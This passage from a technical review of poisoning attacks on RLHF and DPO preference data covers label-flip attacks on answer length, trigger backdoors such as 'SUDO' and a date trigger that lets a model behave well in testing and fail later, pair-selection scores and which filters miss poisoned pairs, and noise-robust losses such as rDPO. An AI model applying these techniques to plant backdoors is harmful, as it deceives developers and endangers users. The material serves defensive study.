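An attacker may not have a clean reward model for the filter, but harmfulness scores can replace it. When Wang and colleagues used scores from BeaverDam-7B instead, the attack worked slightly better, with a mean length of 90.8 tokens and 8.3% harmful answers. The lower harm figure calls for some caution because BeaverDam-7B was also used to judge the final answers. Leaving pairs unflipped when they are clear-cut by BeaverDam-7B's scores may preserve the distinctions those scores capture and lose others.

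With RankPoison at a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 3,300 flips, fewer than half of the answers were longer than the clean model's, and the same was true of Random Flip. Wang and colleagues put the minimum rate for RankPoison at 3%, or about 9,900 flips, which is more than 30 times as many as Wu and colleagues used to make a PPO-trained model favour one target response.

RankPoison became less effective when it flipped more than 5% of the labels. Its filter keeps only a quarter of the dataset, so an attacker who wants to flip 20% must use most of that quarter, including pairs whose answers differ little in length.

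### Other models and datasets

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with two other base models and with the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons between assistant answers.

| Change from the main experiment | Mean length, clean | Mean length, RankPoison | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful, clean | Harmful, RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 85.6 | 73.1% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
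| LLaMA-13B | 68.3 | 84.5 | 73.7% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| HH-RLHF dataset | 42.3 | 55.1 | 69.1% | 20.8% | 20.4% |
| OPT-6.7B | 54.6 | 60.9 | 50.2% | 41.0% | not reported |

The attack had little effect on OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta. Clean training had not made that model safe either, so it may have responded weakly to RLHF. Sampling tokens instead of always taking the most probable one made little difference to the main result. With sampling, 70.9% of answers were longer than the clean model's, and 10.3% were harmful.

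Kusaka and colleagues independently reran RankPoison with DPO, again flipping 5% of the labels. On 73,907 pairs from a different release of PKU-SafeRLHF, answers grew by 44% for Phi-3.5-mini, 29% for Llama-2-7B and 25% for Llama-2-13B. On 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, the increases were 55%, 108% and 163%. The larger models were less affected on PKU-SafeRLHF but more affected on HH-RLHF. These figures average the relative change on each prompt, so a few prompts that the clean model answers very briefly can raise them considerably. The 163% has a standard error of 55 percentage points. Still, the rerun shows that the attack works on newer models and does not depend on PPO.

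Kusaka and colleagues measured only length, so the evidence that RankPoison preserves safety comes from Wang and colleagues alone.

### Does the model stay safe?

In the main experiment, the poisoned model's rate of harmful answers was 2.5 percentage points higher than the clean model's, an increase of a third. Wang and colleagues still conclude that RankPoison maintains good safety performance. The rate barely changed in the runs with LLaMA-13B and HH-RLHF. The tables give a single figure for each condition and no error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

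The rise in the clean reward model's mean score, from 2.54 to 2.69, is weaker supporting evidence than it looks, because the attacker had used that same model to decide which flips to avoid. The number of harmful answers also grew even though the mean rose.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the two models' answers for helpfulness. It preferred the poisoned model's answer on 17.8% of questions and the clean model's on 11.6%, with ties on the rest. But its instructions were to rate "helpfulness and level of detail", which favours longer answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers anyway. Another test measured perplexity, or how well a model predicts a given text, on a set of answers written by GPT-4. The poisoned model scored 5.80 and the clean one 5.81, which shows that the poisoned model kept its general language ability, but this doesn't test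 the answers it writes itself.

In another comparison, GPT-4 checked for both of the attacker's aims at once. It judged 47.8% of RankPoison's answers to be longer than the clean model's and equally harmless, compared with 31.9% of Random Flip's. Since 73.1% of RankPoison's answers were longer, about a third of those apparently failed the harmlessness test, if GPT-4 judged length correctly.

The filter clearly limits the damage, but "preserved" is too strong a word for the main result.

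### Questions that begin with "How"

Wang and colleagues also tried to lengthen only the answers to questions that begin with "How". They flipped only pairs with this cue and tightened the filter to 10% of the dataset, because fewer than a quarter of the pairs contained the cue.

| Measure | "How", clean | "How", RankPoison | Other prompts, clean | Other prompts, RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
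| Mean answer length in tokens | 65.3 | 80.8 | 62.3 | 71.1 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 70.2% | – | 54.4% |
| Harmful answers | 1.9% | 2.6% | 8.5% | 14.3% |
| Reward model scored the longer answer higher | 32.9% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 44.3% |
| Reward model scored the safer answer higher | 71.0% | 60.2% | 69.7% | 70.1% |

The reward model learned the cue almost perfectly. Its preference for longer answers nearly doubled on "How" questions and hardly changed on other questions. The language model was less selective, because its answers to "How" questions grew by 24% but its other answers grew too, by 14%.

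The reward model became almost 11 percentage points less accurate at recognising the safer answer on "How" questions, but stayed accurate on other prompts. Yet harmful answers rose only slightly on "How" questions and rose from 8.5% to 14.3% on the others. A developer who tested only the reward model would therefore look for the problem in "How" questions, although harmful answers increased mainly on other prompts. PPO trains one network on all prompts, so what it learns from one kind of question can affect its answers to another, but this does not explain why the increase was larger where the reward model was still accurate.

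This makes the "How" variant less stealthy than the main attack. Random Flip did even worse, as 19.6% of its answers to prompts without the cue were harmful and its answers to prompts with the cue were not clearly longer.

### From a poisoned reward model to a changed language model

Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that a reward model's accuracy is only weakly related to how the final policy behaves. Their tests of training time show the same problem. The reward model favoured long answers most strongly when they trained it for one pass over the data instead of the usual two, yet the language model trained with it wrote the shortest answers of any setting they tried. Longer PPO training made answers longer and less often harmful.

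Yang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such surprises. Their result describes how flips change how a reward model trains, but the effect on the policy also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the policies the network can represent.

In experiments with injection attacks, too, a learned preference did not always change the model's answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues could change the language model only when the poisoned reward model scored the attacker's kind of answer above the preferred one in at least 82.8% of test comparisons. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the pairs used for DPO favoured answers with a negative stance towards AI. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but their answers to new prompts only partly reflected that preference. Length may be an unusually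 easy target because a model can lengthen almost any answer by repeating itself.

### Access to the data and newer reward models

RankPoison is designed for an attacker who can see and change the whole dataset. An annotator could apply the same rules to their own share of the pairs, but one who labels a tenth of the data would have to flip 30% of those pairs to reach an overall rate of 3%. The filter lets through only 25%, so they would also have to make flips that it rejects, which do more damage to safety. The attack is therefore better suited to someone who handles the finished dataset than to a single annotator.

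The largest model in either group's experiments has 13 billion parameters. Since those experiments, developers have become more alert to length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model, built on DeBERTa, favours wordy answers, while some state-of-the-art reward models overcorrect and penalise them. A correction for length should work whether the bias comes from an attacker or from honest annotators, so it should weaken RankPoison, but no one seems to have tested this. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that removing one bias can redirect training towards other superficial features, so an attacker might choose a trait other than length.

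### Punctuation, tone and other traits

Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. They did not report how this affected safety.

This change is much larger than the change in length, possibly because most pairs differ in length but few differ in exclamation marks. If exclamation marks are rare in the dataset, 16,500 flips could outnumber the unflipped labels that counteract them.

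Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation, though they added new pairs instead of flipping labels. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a dataset, so that no honest labels involved these features. They then added pairs in which the formatted answer won and trained a reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Without added pairs, the reward model preferred bold text to the same text without bold in 57.5% of comparisons. Adding about 500 bold pairs, or 0.7% of the dataset, raised this share to 88%. For lists, adding about 100 pairs raised the share from 51% to 71.5%.

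*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* reports flips aimed at hate speech. The attacker runs the software that a developer uses for training, and so can access the whole dataset. The experiment used 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, a quarter of which contained hate speech. Flipping all the hate-speech pairs lowered a small reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1%. After PPO training, GPT-2 models with 117 to 762 million parameters wrote answers that a clean reward model generally scored lower, even when the attacker had flipped only a quarter of the hate-speech pairs. The evidence is mainly shifts in these scores, and the paper does not count hateful answers.

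Truthfulness and honesty seem harder to damage than helpfulness and instruction-following. Fu and colleagues used their answer-swapping trigger attack to poison 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for these four qualities. Across 22 models, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on a reward model's scale when the trigger was present, and instruction-following fell by 15 to 48. Truthfulness fell by at most 20 points and honesty by at most 12. Models may learn unhelpfulness more easily because it can be a general style, while an untruthful answer has to be wrong about something in particular. The dataset may also contain fewer pairs that differ clearly in honesty.

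No published experiment seems to use label flips to make a model more sycophantic (more likely to agree with or flatter the user) or to make it refuse harmless requests. In the closest work on sycophancy, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) changed no labels. It selected 25,000 of 740,000 existing preference pairs in which instructing a model to be sycophantic increased its preference for the winning answer. DPO on these pairs made models more sycophantic than DPO on a random selection. Choosing which pairs to keep from ordinary preference data can therefore be enough to shift this trait.

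The number of flips needed for the same effect depends on how strongly honest labels already favour agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers validate the user slightly more than rejected ones on average, with many ties. The difference varies between datasets and is often largest where agreement is appropriate. Where it is small, relatively few flips might be enough to reverse it.

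## Flips with and without a trigger in direct preference optimization

To undo a model's safety training without changing the prompts, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip the labels on about 25% of the preference pairs. The most often quoted figure, 0.5%, comes from attacks that flip the label and also add a trigger to the prompt.

### A secret word under PPO

Rando and Tramèr introduced the attack in 2023, against PPO. They picked a random share of the 42,537 pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, added "SUDO" to the end of their prompts, and flipped their labels. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the poisoned dataset.

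The reward model was easy to poison. Without poisoning, the 7B version scored the safer answer higher in 73.3% of test pairs that contained the trigger. This fell to 42.5% with 0.5% of the training pairs poisoned (about 212), and to 30.4% with 4% poisoned. The language model was much harder to change. With 4% poisoned, it still gave safe answers to prompts ending in "SUDO", and the harmful behaviour appeared only at 5%, for both model sizes.

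The reward model hardly changed between 4% and 5% poisoning, so its accuracy alone does not explain why the language model changed. Part of the reason may be that PPO reused the prompts from the preference data, so more poisoned pairs meant more triggered prompts on which the language model could produce a harmful answer and receive a high reward. When PPO ran for two passes over the data instead of one, 3% was enough for the attack to work, though the effect was weaker. Poisoning 3% was also enough when the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder, but then the trigger had limited effect on other topics.

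Choosing the pairs with the widest gap in harmlessness did not reliably help the attacker. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it left the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts at 49.1%, which is worse for the attacker than the 42.5% from random choice. At 3%, it worked better than random choice, with accuracy at 29.0% compared with 38.2%.

### How the DPO score ranks pairs

Against DPO, choosing the pairs well makes a large difference. Pathmanathan and colleagues first train a clean model with DPO and use it to compute a score for each pair:

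s = β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]

Each pair's score is the gap between the rewards that the clean model implicitly gives the two answers. The attacker poisons the pairs with the highest scores.

The reason for this choice lies in the gradient of the DPO loss, which for a single pair is

∇loss = −β · σ(−s) · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

The factor σ(−s) is the pair's weight in training. As with a reward model, a clear-cut pair has a small weight when its label is correct and a large weight when its label is flipped. At s = 3, flipping the label raises the weight from 0.05 to 0.95.

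The weights do not fully explain why the score works so well, because a flip changes a label's push on the gap by the same amount for every pair. What varies is the expression in square brackets. In a log-linear policy, the gradient shift that Yang and colleagues derive is β times the pair's feature difference Δψ, and the score is

s = β · Δψ · (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ holds the parameters of the reference policy and θ those of the clean model. The score therefore measures how far a flip pushes the model back along the path that clean training took. If that training taught the model to be harmless, flipping the highest-scoring pairs is the most direct way to undo it. RankPoison, the attack on answer length, chooses pairs with small gaps for the opposite reason, since its attacker wants to keep the safety training. For a network with 7 billion parameters this account is only approximate.

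### Trigger attacks on three 7B models

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same 42,537 pairs to train Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole network, and set β to 0.1. As in the PPO experiments, they added a trigger to each poisoned prompt and flipped its label.

They tested each model on 200 prompts, with and without the trigger. One measure of harm is how far a clean reward model's score falls when the trigger is present. The other is GPT-4's rating of the answer to the triggered prompt, from 1 (declines a prohibited request) to 5 (fully carries it out). The table gives results after five passes over the data. In each cell, the first number is for randomly chosen pairs and the second is for pairs chosen by score.

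| Poisoning rate | Pairs | Llama 2, GPT-4 rating | Llama 2, fall in reward | Mistral, fall in reward | Gemma, fall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 / 2.28 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.37 / 0.08 | – |
| 0.5% | 212 | 2.26 / 3.42 | 0.08 / 2.46 | 0.14 / 1.62 | −0.12 / 2.49 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 / 3.46 | 0.36 / 2.95 | 0.58 / 4.57 | 1.80 / 5.00 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 3.43 / 4.24 | 3.02 / 5.55 | 3.01 / 6.22 | 5.25 / 5.98 |
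| 5% | 2,127 | 2.93 / 4.32 | 4.26 / 5.80 | 3.57 / 6.85 | 6.27 / 7.23 |

The 0.5% figure comes mainly from Llama 2, where 212 pairs chosen by score had the same effect on GPT-4's rating as 1,701 random ones. This is close to a best case. After two passes instead of five, the rating was 2.09 at 0.5%, compared with 2.45 for random choice at 4%. On Mistral and Gemma, 0.5% chosen by score did about half as much harm as 4% chosen at random.

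A safer summary uses the 1% rate, at which 425 pairs chosen by score did about as much harm as 1,701 random pairs, or more, on all three models. So choosing by score fairly consistently cuts the number of poisoned pairs needed for similar harm to about a quarter, and to an eighth in the best case.

More elaborate ways to choose pairs did not improve on choosing them by score. Ranking pairs by how closely their gradients aligned with the average gradient beat random choice but not the score. Spreading the poisoned pairs over different kinds of harmful request, in case the highest-scoring pairs covered too few, made little difference.

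Filters that work on poisoned image data mostly failed here. The poisoned pairs did not stand out in the model's internal representations, and their gradients did not form large clusters. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned ones. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught 60% of the poisoned pairs chosen by score, possibly because the model had learned the trigger so well that these pairs were easy to predict. This filter was much less effective against those chosen at random.

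### The same attack with labels alone

In the label-only attack, Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels in Mistral 7B's training data without changing the prompts. Flipping 25% of the labels (about 10,600), chosen by score, did about as much harm as flipping 50% (about 21,300) at random. Even trigger attacks on randomly chosen pairs did more harm than label-only attacks on pairs chosen by score.

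If half of the labels are flipped at random, each label is equally likely to favour either answer, so the labels carry no information about which answer is safer. The ideal DPO policy for such data is the reference policy. The flips chosen by score therefore seem to have cancelled roughly what the preference labels would have taught. This is a serious loss of safety, but it does not teach the model to prefer harmful answers.

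A rough calculation gives a similar rate. The clean 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained on this dataset matched about 73% of the test labels. If the same share of training labels favour the response that such a model would score as more harmless, an attacker who flips only those labels has to flip 23% of the dataset to reach an even split. This figure may be close to 25% partly by luck, because some pairs influence training more than others.

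A trigger greatly reduces the share of labels an attacker must flip, though probably by less than the factor of 50 between 0.5% and 25%. The 0.5% result is for Llama 2, and the 25% result is for Mistral, which needed about 1% for a strong effect even with a trigger. The measures of harm also differ. For trigger attacks, the researchers compared one model's answers with and without the trigger. For label-only attacks, they compared a poisoned model with a clean one. The gap is still far too wide for these differences to explain.

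Pathmanathan and colleagues consider a rate of 25% impractical for a real attacker. They conclude that developers should protect the prompts, or check them for changes, when collecting preferences.

### Why a trigger makes poisoning cheap

A trigger is cheap mainly because a secret word appears in no honest pair, so the attacker has no majority to overturn.

If this explanation is right, unusual triggers should work better than common ones, and Fu and colleagues found that they usually do. With 3% of the pairs poisoned, their models learned to mention Tesla when a prompt contained a trigger. The table gives the percentage-point increase in answers that mentioned Tesla.

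| Trigger | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |

"Please", like "How" in the attack on answer length, is common in ordinary requests, so many honest pairs probably teach the model to ignore it. But a cue's frequency cannot be the only factor, because "What do you think?" also fits naturally at the end of a question and it worked well on one of the two models.

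A trigger can also be a rule instead of a fixed phrase. Fu and colleagues added the current year to every prompt, using 2022 or 2023 for clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 for poisoned ones. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It stayed low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although neither year appeared in training. An attacker could use this to create a model that behaves well during testing but stops doing so after a certain date.

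The number of opposing labels also explains why Wu and colleagues could push one answer to the top of a reward model's ranking by flipping only 0.3% of the labels, without a trigger. Only the labels on similar answers counteracted those flips. In a harmlessness dataset, nearly every pair affects how safe the model is in general, so an attacker who wants to make it unsafe on all prompts has to counteract nearly all the labels.

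### Training time, the penalty and the choice of model

More passes over the data strengthened attacks that had already begun to work. On Mistral, poisoning a random 5% of pairs lowered reward by 1.57 after two passes and by 3.57 after five. On Llama 2, poisoning 0.5% of pairs chosen by score lowered reward by 0.78 after two passes and by 2.46 after five. With 0.5% chosen at random, neither model showed a clear effect even after five passes. On Gemma, poisoning pairs chosen by score had nearly its full effect after two passes.

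A lower β also made attacks more harmful in tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues, who used trigger attacks on Llama 2 7B at poisoning rates of 4% and 5%. Lowering β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so training can change the model more. β also scales the gradient from each flipped pair, so one might expect a lower β to weaken attacks instead.

They did not measure the effect of β on label-only attacks, which could be quite different. A lower β amplifies whichever preference the labels favour on balance. On triggered prompts, the attacker supplies all the labels and so chooses that preference. Without a trigger, if the attacker has flipped too few labels to overturn the majority, a lower β would also strengthen the effect of the honest labels.

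The score depends on the model, so an attacker who does not know which model the developer will train may choose the wrong pairs. Among the top 0.5% of pairs, the lists for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, or about 47 pairs, compared with about one expected by chance. Llama 2's list had almost no overlap with either. This suggests an attacker could sometimes use an open model to choose pairs for a closed one, but only if the two models score pairs similarly. Comparing lists also gives weaker evidence than training one model on pairs chosen with another.

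### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

Pathmanathan and colleagues present DPO as more vulnerable than PPO because poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough against DPO, while PPO required about 4% to 5%. But the attacks behind these figures differed in how the attacker chose pairs as well as in the training algorithm. When they poisoned 10% of the pairs at random and used a β of 0.1 for both algorithms, DPO and PPO did similarly badly. This evidence suggests that DPO is easier to attack because choosing pairs by score works well against it.

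*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found a larger difference on newer models, even with randomly chosen poisoned pairs. The trigger was an ordinary phrase, "I need an honest answer, no games." With clean fine-tuning data, poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs made Qwen3 1.7B comply with 92.8% of triggered harmful requests, and poisoning 2% raised this to 100%. Poisoning the reward model alone had almost no effect after PPO, even at 5%.

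These rates for DPO are lower than those Pathmanathan and colleagues reported for random pairs. One reason may be that the later experiments trained the whole network instead of using LoRA. They also counted any agreement to help as a success, including "I'm here to help with that request," whereas GPT-4's ratings depend on how harmful the answer is. The comparison with PPO is also uneven because the PPO runs used LoRA and a β of 0.3, while the DPO runs used full training and a β of 0.1.

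With PPO, Llama 3 8B's triggered answers became more harmful only when the attacker poisoned both the supervised fine-tuning examples and the reward model's training data. PPO can only reward answers that the language model writes. If fine-tuning has taught the model to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger, it may never write the harmful answers that the poisoned reward model would score highly. Qwen3 1.7B resisted even the combined attack, at reward model poisoning rates of up to 10%.

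This result is relevant to the earlier PPO experiments because Rando and Tramèr left their poisoned pairs in the fine-tuning data, although they state that the attack also works when that data is clean. The two papers used different models, triggers and settings, so the disagreement is unresolved.

An attacker who poisons both the fine-tuning data and the DPO preference data needs less poison in each. On Qwen3 1.7B, the attack succeeded completely with 0.5% of the fine-tuning refusal examples (about 22) and 1% of the preference pairs poisoned. The fine-tuning poison had no effect by itself because clean DPO training suppressed it.

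Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer reinforcement learning method, can score answers with a fixed rule, such as one that checks the solution to a mathematics problem. Training then uses no preference labels that an attacker could flip. Developers still need some form of preference data for qualities that a rule cannot check.

### Attackers who can write answers

An attacker on preference data may be able to flip labels, change prompts or write answers. The main experiments differ in which of these actions they allow.

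| Attack | Flips labels | Changes prompts | Writes answers | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, PPO | yes | yes | no | 5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, trigger | yes | yes | no | 0.5–5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, labels alone | yes | no | no | 25% |
| Fu and colleagues, swapped answers | yes | yes | no | 5% |
| Fu and colleagues, inserted names | no | yes | yes | 3% |
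| Baumgärtner and colleagues | no | no | yes | 1–4.6% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues used neither flipped labels nor a trigger, yet their attack needed far fewer pairs than the label-only attack on safety. Writing new answers can serve the same purpose as a trigger. If few honest pairs mention Coca-Cola, for example, an attacker can add pairs in which the answer praising it is preferred, and few honest labels will contradict them.

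The attack added 3,500 pairs to the 349,000 in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and 2,000 pairs to the 44,000 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The language model, the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 XXL, was trained with best-of-N, in which it writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on that one. The attack counted as successful if at least 10% of answers mentioned the target in the intended tone. After three rounds, it had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. Favourable mentions were easier to produce than unfavourable ones. On HH-RLHF, each of the six targets was mentioned favourably in at least 95% of answers, even when the prompt was unrelated to it.

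As in the PPO experiments, the fine-tuning data contained poison. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to pick from the poisoned language model's answers, it rarely picked answers that mentioned the target until those answers had become the majority. The researchers therefore recommend taking the data for fine-tuning and preference training from different sources.

Fu and colleagues measured how the effect of inserted names depends on the poisoning rate, which they varied from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, their fitted formula is

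log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the share by about four. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but the formula implies otherwise. It gives a share of 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% at a rate of 0.1%, and 4.5% at a rate of 3%. Low rates do very little in this attack, and most of the growth comes at the upper end of the range.

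### Larger models and newer training losses

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 32B, the largest model in these experiments, with DPO. Their attack with swapped answers and a trigger lowered its quality by an average of 33.5 points, the most of all 22 models, and lowered OLMo 1B's by 13.1 points, the least. Mentions of the inserted names did not follow model size in the same way. The share of answers containing them rose by 82 percentage points for Qwen 1.5 14B and by less than one point for Yi 1.5 9B.

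Newer losses offered only modest protection. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, where the same swapping attack targeted helpfulness and harmlessness. IPO, SimPO and rDPO are variants of DPO, with rDPO designed for random label noise. SLiC-HF applies a different loss to the difference between the two answers' probabilities.

| Training method | Average loss of quality with the trigger | Stealth score |
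|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 93.5 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 95.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 95.4 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 95.7 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 88.4 |

IPO reduced the damage by about a quarter, which Fu and colleagues attribute partly to its tendency to overfit less than DPO. IPO's lower stealth score means that poisoning changed the model more when the trigger was absent, so part of the benefit may have come with worse responses to ordinary prompts.

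User feedback can also poison models trained with other losses. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), the attacker elicits false answers from a model and rates them highly. The attack worked about equally well with DPO and with KTO, which learns from ratings of single answers. With 10% of 2,000 DPO pairs poisoned, the effect appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers but only 5% of open-ended ones.

Label-only attacks have received much less attention than trigger attacks. In the most recent test, Jian and Yang (2026, *TPO*) flipped varying shares of the labels used to train Llama 3.2 1B, choosing either random pairs or those with the largest reward gap. Every training method they tried lost accuracy as more labels were flipped. rDPO did best when the flips were random, but not when they were chosen by reward gap. The test measured how well the model ranked clean test pairs, not how harmful its answers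 were. For label-only attacks on safety in DPO, the largest model tested still seems to be Mistral 7B.

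## Random label errors and the tools built for them

The rDPO loss in Jian and Yang's test is one of several training methods designed for accidental labeling errors. A developer worried about poisoned labels would probably try one of these methods first. Researchers have often tested them on accidental errors, but rarely against an attacker.

### How often annotators disagree

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which gives a rough estimate of their error rate. If every pair has a right answer and each labeller independently misses it with the same probability e, two labellers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so e is about 16%.

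Agreement on HH-RLHF is lower. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites 63% agreement between the dataset's annotators and researchers, which gives an error rate of about a quarter under the same formula. In Wu's own study, fifty paid online participants chose the recorded winner in only 56.1% of cases, not far from chance. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as an error, since two people can honestly prefer different answers. The same paper argues that errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Many of the methods below instead assume one error rate for the whole dataset.

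Software can also produce wrong labels. Wu recalls a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. No one noticed the bug until months after release, when someone inspected the data by hand.

Annotators are also poor at noticing that someone has changed their choice. Participants in Wu's study had to justify some of their choices on a page that showed only the chosen answer. In 200 cases, the page instead showed the other answer, presented as their choice, and participants noticed 9% of the time. Asking annotators to confirm their recorded labels would therefore be a weak check against flips, at least if they see only one of the two answers.

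### What random flips do to a model

Wenbin Wu also made the most detailed recent measurement. Wu trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, on all 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF with 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped at random. Each figure is an average of five runs for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

Accuracy on clean test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped, and DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% when 30% were flipped. The margin, the average amount by which the preferred answer outscored the rejected one, shrank much faster, halving at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

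The Bradley–Terry model predicts roughly this pattern. If nine judges in ten prefer answer A, randomly flipping 10% of the labels leaves 82% favouring A, and flipping 30% leaves 66%. The gap in score shrinks from 2.20 with no flips to 1.52 at 10% and 0.66 at 30%, but A stays ahead at any flip rate below 50%. In this example the gap halves at a flip rate of about 19%, and for very weak preferences it halves at 25%. Both figures lie between Wu's two results.

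Although accuracy held steady, many individual judgments changed. DeBERTa ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the clean model when 10% of the labels were flipped, and 20% when 30% were flipped. The correlation between an answer's score and its length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%. Random label errors may therefore add to the length bias that RankPoison, the attack on answer length, exploits.

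Wu tested the effect on a language model's output by using each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, then scoring the picks with a clean reward model. The benefit of picking shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Yet every corrupted reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

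*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gentle decline on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced by random ones, and 75.7% with half replaced. Random replacements are often right by chance, so fewer labels were flipped than replaced. Accuracy fell less on safety than on reasoning.

DPO loses more, though still gradually. The table gives the share of comparisons that a model trained with DPO won against an opponent.

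| Source and data | Opponent | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), HH-RLHF | model before DPO | 85.4% | – | 80.4% | – | 69.8% |
| The same, summaries of Reddit posts | model before DPO | 72.2% | – | 64.6% | – | 56.1% |
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), UltraFeedback | DPO on clean labels | 50% | 45.9% | – | 34.5% | – |

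Earlier work made DPO look more fragile. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Gao, Alon and Metzler that ten more percentage points of flipped labels can lower performance by 30%. None of the results in the table falls that fast. Theory also predicts gradual harm at first. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) proves error bounds for DPO and related losses that require sharply more data only when noise rates are high or when good and bad answers are hard to tell apart.

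It is less clear which wrong labels do the most damage. Wu also found that flipping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while flipping the 30% with the widest margins, the most clear-cut pairs, left it largely intact. But in Pathmanathan and colleagues' label-only attack on DPO, flipping the clear-cut pairs did more harm than flipping random ones. The two experiments differ in training method, number of passes over the data and measure of harm, and no one seems to have reconciled their results.

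### A loss that cancels random flips

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the assumption that chance flips each label with the same known probability ε, which is below one half. Let L(w, l) be the ordinary loss when the record names w as the winner, and L(l, w) the loss with the label reversed. The aim is a new loss M whose average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. If w is the true winner, the record is right with probability 1 − ε, so M has to satisfy

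(1 − ε)·M(w, l) + ε·M(l, w) = L(w, l)

The same has to hold if l is the true winner:

(1 − ε)·M(l, w) + ε·M(w, l) = L(l, w)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes M(l, w). What remains on the left is M(w, l) times (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε. Therefore

M(w, l) = [(1 − ε)·L(w, l) − ε·L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

This is the rDPO loss. If the model gives the better answer in a pair a 90% chance and ε is 0.2, the ordinary loss is 0.105 with the right label and 2.303 with the wrong one. The rDPO loss is −0.627 with the right label and 3.035 with the wrong one. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these two values average 0.105, which is the ordinary loss with the right label.

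The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the push of every label, including the wrong ones. In this example, the right label's push grows from 0.10 to 0.43 and the wrong one's from 0.90 to 1.23. Ordinary DPO would on average push the gap the wrong way here, because 0.8 × 0.10 is less than 0.2 × 0.90. With the correction, the average push is 0.10 in the right direction, the same as with clean labels. The method relies on right labels outnumbering wrong ones wherever the model has something to learn.

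An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), uses the rDPO loss with a plus sign instead of the minus and without the division by 1 − 2ε. It subtracts ε from each label's weight in the gradient, which keeps the model's confidence in any label from rising above 1 − ε. This limits overfitting but biases the model towards uncertainty.

For log-linear policies, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the average reward of the rDPO policy falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to

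(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(k/n)

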